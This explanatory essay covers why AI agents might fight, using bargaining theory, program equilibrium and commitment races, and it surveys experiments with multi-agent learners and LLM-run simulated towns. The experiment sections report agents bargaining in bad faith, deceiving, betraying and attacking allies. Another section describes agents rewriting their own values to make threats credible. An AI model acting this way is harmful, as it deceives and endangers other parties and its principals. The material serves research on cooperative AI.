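This is another game of Chicken. An agent does better by binding itself if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 30%, committing is worth 0.505 and staying flexible 0.485. Both commit, and they end up in a war neither wanted. Neither agent had secrets about its strength or what it would lose by fighting, and both kept their word. They made incompatible commitments because each had to choose before it knew what the other had done.

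### A fuller list of causes

The essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extends Fearon's list to six causes of costly conflict between rational agents, meaning agents that maximise expected utility.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | A demands 0.85 because it cannot check B's costs |
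| Inability to commit to a deal | A attacks before B grows stronger |
| An indivisible good and no way to randomise | Only one agent can control a network, and they have no means of drawing lots |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to, though both would prefer to catch a stag together |
| Miscoordination | Both agents bind themselves to demanding 0.55 |
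| Fear that the other side punishes cooperators | An agent rules out any deal because it expects to suffer for being willing to make one |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, though he thinks two of its causes, a bad equilibrium and fear of punishment for cooperating, are unlikely to arise. The agents are either in equilibrium or not. If they are in equilibrium but do not know everything relevant about each other, private information may be the cause. If they do know everything relevant, a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010 applies to agents that can make promises conditional on one another's promises and can randomise together. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to commit, or unable to randomise over something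 indivisible. If a good equilibrium exists, they may still have settled into a bad one.

Agents that are out of equilibrium have misjudged each other. Each may have followed a strategy that could have led to a good outcome, but the strategies did not match. Otherwise, at least one agent followed a strategy that could not lead to a good outcome against any opponent. Clifton thinks this would make sense only if that agent feared being punished for cooperating.

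The list is complete partly because its categories are so broad. "Miscoordination" covers most of the ways agents can be wrong about each other's plans, so the list is more useful for sorting conflicts than for predicting them. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article, makes a similar objection to Fearon, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The private information example fits this, since A makes the same demand every time and B's hidden costs determine whether war follows.

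The causes also overlap, which makes it hard to treat them one at a time. For example, removing uncertainty can do harm when there is also a commitment problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off on average. The AI would do better to keep quiet, but it cannot commit to this because it has a reason to speak once it has seen the facts.

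The argument also applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. Today's language models fit that description imperfectly, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites research in which AI systems depart systematically from equilibrium. Such agents could fight because they reason badly, or stay at peace where the theory predicts war.

### Which causes are likelier among AI systems

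Shifts in power are probably the most worrying cause, because AI capabilities can grow much faster than armies or economies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that private information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before any state succeeds, and that commitment problems matter more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. That state may not want to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival cannot tell and may attack to be safe. Both works are about states, but an AI agent would face the same choice if a competitor were about to overtake it.

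Faster bargaining could offset some of this danger. Powell's condition depends on how far power shifts between one chance to bargain and the next. Agents that can renegotiate every minute might adjust peacefully to steady growth in one agent's power that would be too fast for human diplomats to handle, as long as the rising agent did not dictate all the terms. They would have more trouble adjusting to a sudden breakthrough.

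Private information is also likely to be a serious problem. An observer can count tanks, but an agent's strength may depend on software that outsiders cannot inspect and on how many copies of itself it can run. New weapons have no record in past wars from which to estimate p. An agent that proved its strength by revealing a hidden flaw in a rival's software would lose the advantage, much as Japan would have in 1904. Agents may also lie about their position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites simulations in which AI agents bargained in bad faith, and warns that agents competing for a shared resource can exaggerate their need for it.

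Independently built agents may also have trouble predicting each other. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on how parties reach binding agreements, assumes that everyone shares a correct view of how negotiations will unfold, but concedes that this is a lot to expect of agents with different designers. If their talks end in seconds, they also have little chance to learn by watching each other negotiate. Better tools for making commitments could make the problem worse, because agents could bind themselves to incompatible demands sooner and more firmly. Current models already consider such tactics. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the share of games in which a model reasoned explicitly about commitment ranged from 62% for GPT-5.2 to 85% for Claude.

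Some causes of conflict may matter less among AI systems than among humans. Software can easily draw lots, so indivisible goods should cause little trouble between agents that can commit to the result. Nationalist pride, which some historians blame for overconfidence before wars, may be weaker in AI systems, unless they pick it up from human writing. Agents might inspect each other's code or build a successor that is bound to honour a treaty, which would ease the problems of private information and commitment. But Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can do these things.

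### Why aligning each AI with its principal is not enough

The agents in these examples could all be obedient. Suppose A and B are AI systems working for two companies, and each wants exactly what its company wants. The costs and probabilities are now the companies' own. A still does not know B's costs, and demanding 0.85 is still the best choice for A's company when B is 60% likely to have high costs. The company would approve of the gamble if A explained it. B still has good reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, because a bluff serves its company. An agent's loyalty to its company also does not let it prove to outsiders that the company will keep a promise next year.

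Alignment would still remove some dangers. An aligned agent would not fight out of spite picked up in training that its principal did not share. It would also count its principal's losses as its own, provided it understood them correctly. If A thought its company put the cost of a war at 0.02 when the true figure was 0.1, it would demand 0.85 whenever the chance that B had high costs was above 19%. An agent that knew the true cost would make that demand only above 33%.

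The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers when an aligned agent could enter a conflict that its principal, on reflection, would not have endorsed. The agent must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants, and consulting the principal must also fail to prevent the conflict. By the time the agent asks, its design may already prevent it from making credible promises, its own advice may have distorted the principal's judgment, or a disaster may have left nobody able to intervene. According to the essay, aligned AI assistants could do much of the research on avoiding conflict, but the agents might make harmful commitments before that research was finished.

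Even when consultation works, it only returns the decision to people. The two companies would then have to settle the dispute themselves, still unsure of each other's costs and unable to guarantee what they would do once one of them had the stronger AI.

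## Could AI agents make binding deals that humans cannot?

Software agents may be able to make binding deals that humans can't if each can check how the other will act before relying on it. People can't read one another's intentions, so they back up their promises with courts, deposits and reputations. But a computer program can read another program's code. If an agent hands its decision to a program that it can't later change, the other side can see in advance what the program will do, and no court has to enforce the deal. Theorists have shown that agents of this kind could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and avoid many of the wars that rational agents would otherwise fight. Today's AI agents, however, are much harder to read than the programs in these proofs.

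### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the prisoner's dilemma so that the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's text, then cooperates or defects. The players still meet only once. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the two programs form an equilibrium. In the ordinary game, an agent gains by defecting because its choice doesn't affect what the other does, but here changing its program also changes the other's action.

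The method also works in other games and with more than two players. Each program contains a planned action for every player and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach any average payoffs they could produce by acting independently, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if one player's program always defects, the other gains nothing by changing its own.

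The matching test fails if one programmer adds a space or writes the same rule in another language, and both programs then defect. Two companies that built their agents separately would almost never produce identical texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to vet each of them in advance.

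A program could instead run its opponent's program and copy what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, and otherwise does what the opponent would do against it. If it skips the simulation 5% of the time, two copies simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates, and every level above then copies that. A program that always defects gets 4 from it in 5% of meetings and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type treat two opponents alike if they act alike, even if their code differs.

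### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace matching with mathematical proof. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can defect against FairBot while it cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which one occurs. It states that if a formal system can prove "if a proof of P exists, then P is true", it can also prove P.

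Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate, making P true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove that if a proof of P exists, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. A real program can't search forever, but it can check every proof up to a certain length, and the result still holds if that limit is high enough. The search may be far too slow to be practical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents the theory of programs with limited searches in a form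 that proof-checking software can verify.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which gives it 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Transparency therefore doesn't protect an agent whose ethics require it to cooperate with everyone, because others can see that they can safely exploit it.

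These results assume that each agent sees the other's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues also model agents with partial information, such as one that knows only which company or family of models its opponent comes from. In their experiments with programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation when the more successful programs spread through a population.

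### What conditional promises can achieve

FairBot's rule is a conditional promise, and such promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each side's promise depend on the other side's promise, not on the action that results. In another example, a divorcing couple can hire "flexible" lawyers, who cooperate only if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer. If both spouses do so, neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer.

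Under the paper's theorem, which underlies Clifton's list of causes, conditional promises and shared lotteries can make any deal an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of actions, provided both players know all the payoffs and each side's commitment can respond to the other's. Neither player has to commit. According to Kalai and colleagues, the same technique works with more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate.

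Drawing lots is useful when only one agent can have what both want, such as control of a network. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both fight for it. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If each decides independently at random, using the same odds, they can average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. They would average 5 each with a binding coin toss. They can do this without a third party by each submitting a sealed 1 or 2, with one agent winning if the numbers match and the other if they differ. As long as one of them picks at random, with equal odds, the other can't change the odds of winning.

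The theorem shows that good deals can be stable, but not which deal the agents will choose. Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in a real estate office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. Talking should help them choose one, but if they prefer different contracts, each has a reason to hold out. Conditional promises can also harm outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none gains by cutting its own, and customers pay the monopoly price.

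### Revealing secrets on conditions

Private information makes deals harder to reach. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theory to players with private information, but conditional promises then achieve only deals that give no player a reason to misrepresent what they know.

Software agents might be able to prove what they know. In the earlier example, A demanded 0.85 of a pie because it could not tell whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.35, and war followed in 40% of cases. Suppose B could prove its costs by opening its code to A. If its costs were low, B would do so as long as A then left it slightly more than the 0.45 it could get by fighting. If B kept its code closed, A would know that B's costs were high and could safely demand 0.85. There would be no wars, and A's average would rise from 0.67 to almost 0.73.

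But proof may reveal too much, such as a plan of attack or a weakness in B's defences. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, consider agents that can disclose information only to an opponent that has bound itself to a particular agreement. For example, B could reveal a secret weapon if A is bound not to use the knowledge against it and to accept a lottery with the same odds as a war. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Clifton also suggests that agents could have copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to strike a deal.

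### Shared successors and changed values

Two agents could also make a treaty binding by building a successor agent whose goal is to carry out the treaty, and giving it control of their resources. Writers on AI conflict call this a value handshake. It could solve the problem of shifting power, in which A attacks because B will be stronger tomorrow and can't promise to keep sharing. If the successor controls both sides' resources and wants A to have seven-tenths of each pie, B will have no separate strength to exploit tomorrow. The agents would still have to agree on how much weight the successor gives to each side's values, and each would need to check that the other hadn't kept back any weapons or a copy of itself.

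Developers could do something similar before any conflict starts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares building one joint system with building separate systems that bargain in compatible ways. If every developer joins in, a joint system leaves no separate agents to bargain. With separate systems, the developers would probably have to agree on things like training environments, because a neural network's bargaining rules may be only implicit in what it has learned.

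An agent could also change its own values so that others believe its promises, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an agent would gain 5 units of utility if Alice did it a favour, and it promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 2. Once she has done the favour, the agent is better off keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. But if the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 3, Alice can trust it to give her the reward, so she does the favour. The agent then gains 3 units (5 minus 2) by its original utility function.

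An agent would change its values only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, cared how other agents treated it, and could make the change at least partly visible to them. An agent far more powerful than all others would have no reason to change. Miller and colleagues think that an agent with a few powerful rivals would probably change its values somewhat. If many evenly matched agents were struggling to survive, they might give up nearly all their original values and end up with almost the same ones. Competition would then have produced the agreement that some people hope moral reasoning will bring, though the shared values might not be good.

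These are thought experiments, and the paper acknowledges that an agent which has rewritten its values once might do so again, or might have hidden a switch that restores the old ones. Rewriting values also makes threats credible. An agent could give itself a desire for revenge, or a horror of giving in to blackmail. If one agent has made itself unable to back down from a threat and another has made itself unable to yield, the first will carry out its threat.

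### Can today's agents read each other?

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that feeding one network's numbers into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning. They propose that agents act through ordinary code, which a language model can read well enough to estimate what it will do. Their agents repeatedly rewrote their code in response to each other's and solved several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Agents have less reason to deceive each other in tasks like these than in a bargain between rivals.

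Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models in settings where deception could be advantageous. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. When they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was correct 84% of the time.

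Random errors at that rate would not ruin cooperation. Suppose two agents each want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate back, but misjudge the other 12% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, each would still average about 2.8, while an agent that always defected against such an opponent would average about 1.4. Errors that an opponent causes on purpose are more dangerous.

The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, write programs to play a game against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote new programs, which played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each agent could first read its opponent's previous program. The researchers prompted some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, but did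 not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used these scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score replaced both other types.

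The experiment doesn't show that reading code caused cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, many settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works in repeated games without access to code, so a one-shot game would be a better test of program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they could see each other's strategies.

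Even perfectly readable code binds an agent only if the code controls everything the agent does that affects the deal. A neural network could submit an honest program for one negotiation and act against the deal through another account.

Clifton suggests that AI agents may be able to fight before they can verify each other's promises, partly because designing a more transparent successor could take a long time, and an agent that stopped to do so might fall dangerously behind its rivals. Some obstacles to verification might never go away. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on a huge number of details, others may be able to discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

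### Racing to commit

Better verification does not prevent incompatible commitments, and it can make them more tempting. Suppose that in Chicken, A can read B's program before choosing. If B's program always dares, A does best to swerve, so B gets 7 and A gets 2. This works for B only because A can read its program, and A would gain just as much by binding itself first. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has learned much about the other or thought through the consequences, which writers on AI conflict call a commitment race. If both commit to daring at once, they crash.

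An agent could try to deter this by binding itself to dare against any opponent that always dares. But if the opponent has already bound itself to dare, the commitment causes the crash it was meant to prevent. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, so that if the agents' first demands are incompatible, they try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third if necessary. He also warns that a modest improvement in agents' ability to commit could increase the damage from conflict by encouraging more threats.

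### Different standards of fairness

Agents can also make incompatible demands because they disagree about what is fair. Suppose one deal gives A 8 and B 3, another gives each 5, and they get nothing without a deal. An agent that wants the greatest total will favour the first deal, which adds up to 11 instead of 10, while an agent that values equality will favour the second. Either deal is much better than none, but each agent may have committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair so that others can't exploit it.

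People's standards of fairness vary too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a comparison in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Training could similarly give separately built AI systems different standards. A system might bargain well with partners like those in its training but fail with another developer's system.

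The agents could try to agree on a standard first, but each standard favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over that too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers may find it easier to agree now, while they don't know which of them a given arrangement would favour. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) proposes "norm-adaptive" agents, which can cooperate under more than one standard. But if an agent will accept any standard, others have a reason to pick the one that suits them.

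A proposal by Yudkowsky, which Clifton mentions, limits that temptation. Suppose B thinks an equal split is fair, A demands 60%, and both get nothing if B refuses. If B accepts with a probability just below five-sixths, A gets slightly less than half on average, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its demand. If A sincerely thinks 60% is fair, the two still reach a deal about 83% of the time.

### Making failed bargains less harmful

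Some bargains will probably still fail, so Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In one approach, which they call a safe Pareto improvement, the people or organisations that the agents serve change the agents' instructions. The change leaves each of these people or organisations at least as well off as before, however the agents would have bargained.

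In the earlier example of incompatible commitments, two agents can each stay flexible or bind themselves to demanding 55% of a pie. If both bind themselves, they fight, and each gets 0.4. In one equilibrium, each binds itself half the time, and each averages 0.475. Suppose their principals replace the fight with a less destructive contest that leaves each with 0.46. Each agent now does better by binding itself, whatever the other does, because it gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 if the other is flexible and 0.46 instead of 0.45 if the other is bound. Both therefore bind themselves every time and get 0.46, less than the 0.475 they averaged before.

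To prevent this, the principals can also instruct their agents to bargain as if the contest were as bad as the war. Each agent then still binds itself half the time, but a clash does less damage and the average rises to 0.49. None of the four possible results is worse for either principal than before, so the principals don't need to know how often the agents will clash.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose the fish agent's principal designs it to treat a threat to simulate clouds on a computer exactly like a threat to poison the stream. The farm agent can then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same concessions. If the fish agent refuses and the farm agent carries out the threat, no fish die. The farm agent must believe that the fish agent would react the same way, or it will go back to threatening the stream. Even when the surrogate works, the fish agent is no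 better protected from extortion, because it gives in as often as before.

Safe Pareto improvements also require each side to check that the other's agent is following the new instructions. According to Clifton, the version Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed relies on strong abilities to commit and to disclose information, so agents may not be able to use it while they can fight but can't yet verify each other's promises.

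## What happens in experiments when agents with different ethics share a world?

Researchers have run experiments in which they give agents different ethics and watch how they treat one another. Some of these agents are small learning programs that receive a numerical reward for acting in line with a moral theory. They do pursue the values the researchers chose, but their ethics is only a simple formula. Others are language models prompted to care about something such as tradition or power. These can discuss ethics at length, but they may only be acting out a role. With both kinds, the results depended more on what the agents valued and which agents they dealt with than on how much their values differed.

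### Moral learners in a prisoner's dilemma

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) tested learning agents in pairs. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of the same game, and the researchers ran every pairing 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, utilitarian agents, kind agents and agents with a rule against betraying cooperators always ended up cooperating with one another, despite their different ethics. A selfish agent learned to defect every time and exploited all three. In a version of Chicken, selfish agents exploited these partners in only about 56% of runs, because mutual defection was the worst result for both sides.

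In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then put 16 learners together and let them choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with it, using the same payoffs as in the earlier example. Agents had information only about a possible partner's last move. There were nine types of agent, and each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. The results are averages over 20 runs.

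Each agent learned from its own reward, which for most types differed from the points it scored. The table shows the rewards of the five main types.

| Type | What it gets | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
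| Equality | 1 minus the difference in points divided by their sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |

The other four types reverse the moral ones. One tries to minimize the total, one aims for unequal results, one gets a reward of 5 for any defection, and one gets 5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

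Only the selfish agent faces a real prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian agent's payoff is 2 higher if it cooperates, whatever its partner does. An equality agent gets the same payoff from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, so it only needs to match its partner's move.

With a utilitarian or kind majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end, and both populations took about 13,000 episodes to settle. The kind agents defected more often for a time, while defectors still attracted more partners. With a rule-following majority, cooperation settled at about 60%, although the rule-followers learned early to cooperate almost every time. All three populations had ten agents of these cooperative types, so the difference seems to come from who played whom. An equality majority cooperated less than any of these, and a majority that wanted the lowest total cooperated least.

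### Why rule-followers choose defectors

The rule-followers mostly chose to partner with the agent rewarded for defecting and the one that aimed for the lowest total. Both then defected against them.

This makes sense given their reward. A rule-follower can never get more than 0, so all it can do is avoid the penalty. The agents made a random move in 5% of games, to keep them exploring, and half of those moves were defections. If the partner has just cooperated, an accidental defection brings a penalty of 5, which averages 0.125 per game. There is no penalty if the partner has just defected. A rule-follower's reward doesn't include the points it loses to a defector, so it had no reason to defect in return, even though the rule allowed it.

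When a rule-follower meets an agent rewarded for defecting, both do as well as they can by their own values. The rule-follower avoids its penalty, and the other agent receives 5. The agent whose goal was the lowest total did worse, because the rule-followers kept choosing it and then cooperating, which raised the total.

The rule-followers earned the fewest points of all the types. Tennant and colleagues conclude that narrow norms can lead to self-sabotage and harm a whole population. The rule here covered how an agent treated its partner but not which partners to choose, so the agents could follow it perfectly while rewarding the worst behaviour around them.

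The other pro-social types also generally earned fewer points than the selfish and anti-social ones, because others exploited them or because they passed up chances to exploit others. The experiment did not remove low earners. If developers or customers kept only the highest-earning agents, the pro-social types would probably disappear first.

Selfish agents mostly defected, whichever type was in the majority. The main exception was the population with an equality majority, where they cooperated nearly 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, selfish agents' cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. This may be because an equality agent does best by defecting against a defector, while a utilitarian keeps cooperating and is easy to exploit. In the earlier experiment with pairs, equality agents were also the only moral type that a selfish agent couldn't exploit, though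 there the two defected against each other.

These agents can't talk, refuse to play or join together to punish anyone, and they remember almost nothing about their partners. Real agents might avoid some of the exploitation by sharing information about who cheats. That wouldn't solve the problem with the rule-followers, though, because they already knew who the defectors were.

### Language models that write their own rules

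Two experiments with language models use a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that people recognise across cultures. The values fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure); achievement (success by society's standards); power (control over people and resources) |
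| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint, so as not to upset others or break social norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict.

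Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, created communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on LLaMA-3.1-70B. To give an agent a value, they had the model write a story in which someone faced an ethical dilemma and acted on that value. The agent then drew a description of its own values from the story. Some communities drew all their agents' values from one of the four groups in Schwartz's scheme, some mixed all four, and some had no assigned values. The agents first chatted in pairs for 25 rounds, choosing their own partners and topics. Each then proposed two rules for the community.

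Agents that each had one value formed tight clusters with others that shared their outlook, and rarely talked to agents in other clusters. When each agent had two neighbouring values, clusters still formed, but the overlapping values created more links between them. Agents with no assigned values talked to one another more or less at random. Their conversations were mostly polite small talk, while the agents with values debated subjects such as voting systems and the ethics of technology.

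Huang and colleagues sorted the agents' top-rated rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Among agents with no assigned values, nearly 90% of these rules resembled Rousseau's ideas, stressing inclusion and social harmony. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% did, and another 15.7% resembled Locke's, stressing individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbes, with rules about hierarchy and order. The assigned values had only a modest effect on the agents' politics, probably in part because all the agents ran on the same model, which had a strong tendency towards harmony even without assigned values.

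The results section doesn't support the abstract's claim that extreme diversity makes a community unstable. It describes higher scores in communities with uniform values than in those with no assigned values, and higher scores still in fully mixed ones, though the last gains were smaller. It gives few figures and describes no community that broke down. The scores are also hard to interpret because they partly measure how deep the conversation was, which favours agents that have just been given a moral outlook to talk about.

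The agents in these communities had nothing scarce to compete for. They didn't vote on the rules or have to live under them, so an agent that wanted hierarchy lost nothing when another proposed equality. The experiment shows that agents may sort themselves by their values, which could matter if the clusters later had to divide something, but it doesn't show whether they would fight over it.

### A town with barely enough to live on

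*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added scarcity. Its simulated town, CIVA, starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day to survive and starts with seven to nine. Residents can earn more by working at one of three factories, which divide their output equally among their workers. A factory runs at half its capacity with six workers and at about 86% with twelve, so residents need one another even though they compete for shares. At full capacity, the three factories produce 25 units a day in total, just enough for the original residents.

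Each day, the residents exchange messages and decide what to do. They can explore, change factories, or spend resources to bring a new resident into the town. They can also send gifts, propose merging two factories, or attack someone. An attacker with the same resources as its target wins half the time, and one with two units more wins about 88% of the time. If the attack succeeds, the target dies and the attacker takes everything it had. A failed attack has no effect.

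An attacker in CIVA loses nothing from the fight itself and risks only revenge, unlike the parties in the bargaining model, so a resident that cares only about its own resources has little reason to keep the peace. In one log, a resident short of resources attacked another when its chance of success was 48%.

Zhang and colleagues measure survival by dividing each day's population by the starting population and averaging the result over the whole run, which lasts 50 or 100 days. A town that always has 25 residents scores 1. If the population falls steadily to zero by the last day, the score is about 0.5. A town that grows can score more than 1.

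In the main test, every resident of a town received the same prompt, either for or against one of Schwartz's values. Towns whose residents rejected benevolence or security quickly collapsed. Towns whose residents valued power or stimulation stayed small. When residents rejected tradition, the population briefly boomed, apparently because they were more open to newcomers. Prompts about conformity made almost no difference.

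Different values can't explain these collapses, because everyone in a town had the same prompt. The prompt against benevolence told each resident to put its own advantage first, so the outlook they shared brought them into conflict, as with the identical copies that each want to be the one that helps the user.

### When only some residents are callous

Zhang and colleagues also gave a prompt to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents and left the rest as ordinary GPT-4o. They report that survival changed abruptly when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence, and when about 75% prized power. In an appendix, however, they put the tipping point for benevolence at about 50% and report that survival was already close to zero when about 50% of residents prized power.

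These tests used only 15 residents, with three runs at each level. A quarter of 15 is about four residents, so one early death could change the result considerably. The levels were also too far apart to locate a threshold precisely. Callous agents can probably ruin a town without making up the whole population, but the experiment doesn't show how many it takes.

A separate analysis shows the effect of mixing more clearly. The researchers started towns of 3 to 33 residents and gave half the residents a prompt. From how the populations changed, they estimated the size at which a healthy town settles and the smaller size below which it tends to die out. The two sizes were 19 residents apart in towns with no prompts. When half the residents rejected benevolence, the gap shrank to 5.4, so losing six residents could start a collapse.

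Values that sound harmless could also weaken a town. When half the residents rejected power, the gap shrank to 11.2. In the logs, these residents shared resources and guarded against hierarchy but did little to help the town grow. By contrast, when half rejected tradition, the gap widened slightly, to 21.4.

### Deception and power-seeking

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the logs for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, betrayal and power-seeking. They checked 30 samples of its work by hand and found no errors. Betrayal and deception were both more common when more residents prized power (a correlation of 0.87 for each) and less common when more rejected it. In one log, a resident that valued power invited another to help it attack a third, and attacked the invited resident the same day. In a town without benevolence, a resident sent an ally a gift to strengthen their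 alliance and later attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

Some results were less expected. Valuing power was also associated with more cooperation, since residents formed alliances to attack or defend. Benevolence was associated with more flattery. Valuing tradition was associated with more cooperation and more equal distribution of resources, even though it held back population growth. Population alone therefore leaves out much of what makes a town good or bad to live in.

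The counts of power-seeking are harder to interpret. An action counted as power-seeking if it mainly aimed to gain more control or resources than the resident needed to survive in the short term. But in CIVA, a resident with more resources is harder to kill, so seeking extra resources may just be prudent.

The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' appendix seem to contradict their claim that these behaviours emerged without any instructions beyond the value prompts. They include a sample message inviting the recipient to join an attack, a note that information residents pass on may be true or false, and an order for each resident to stay in character.

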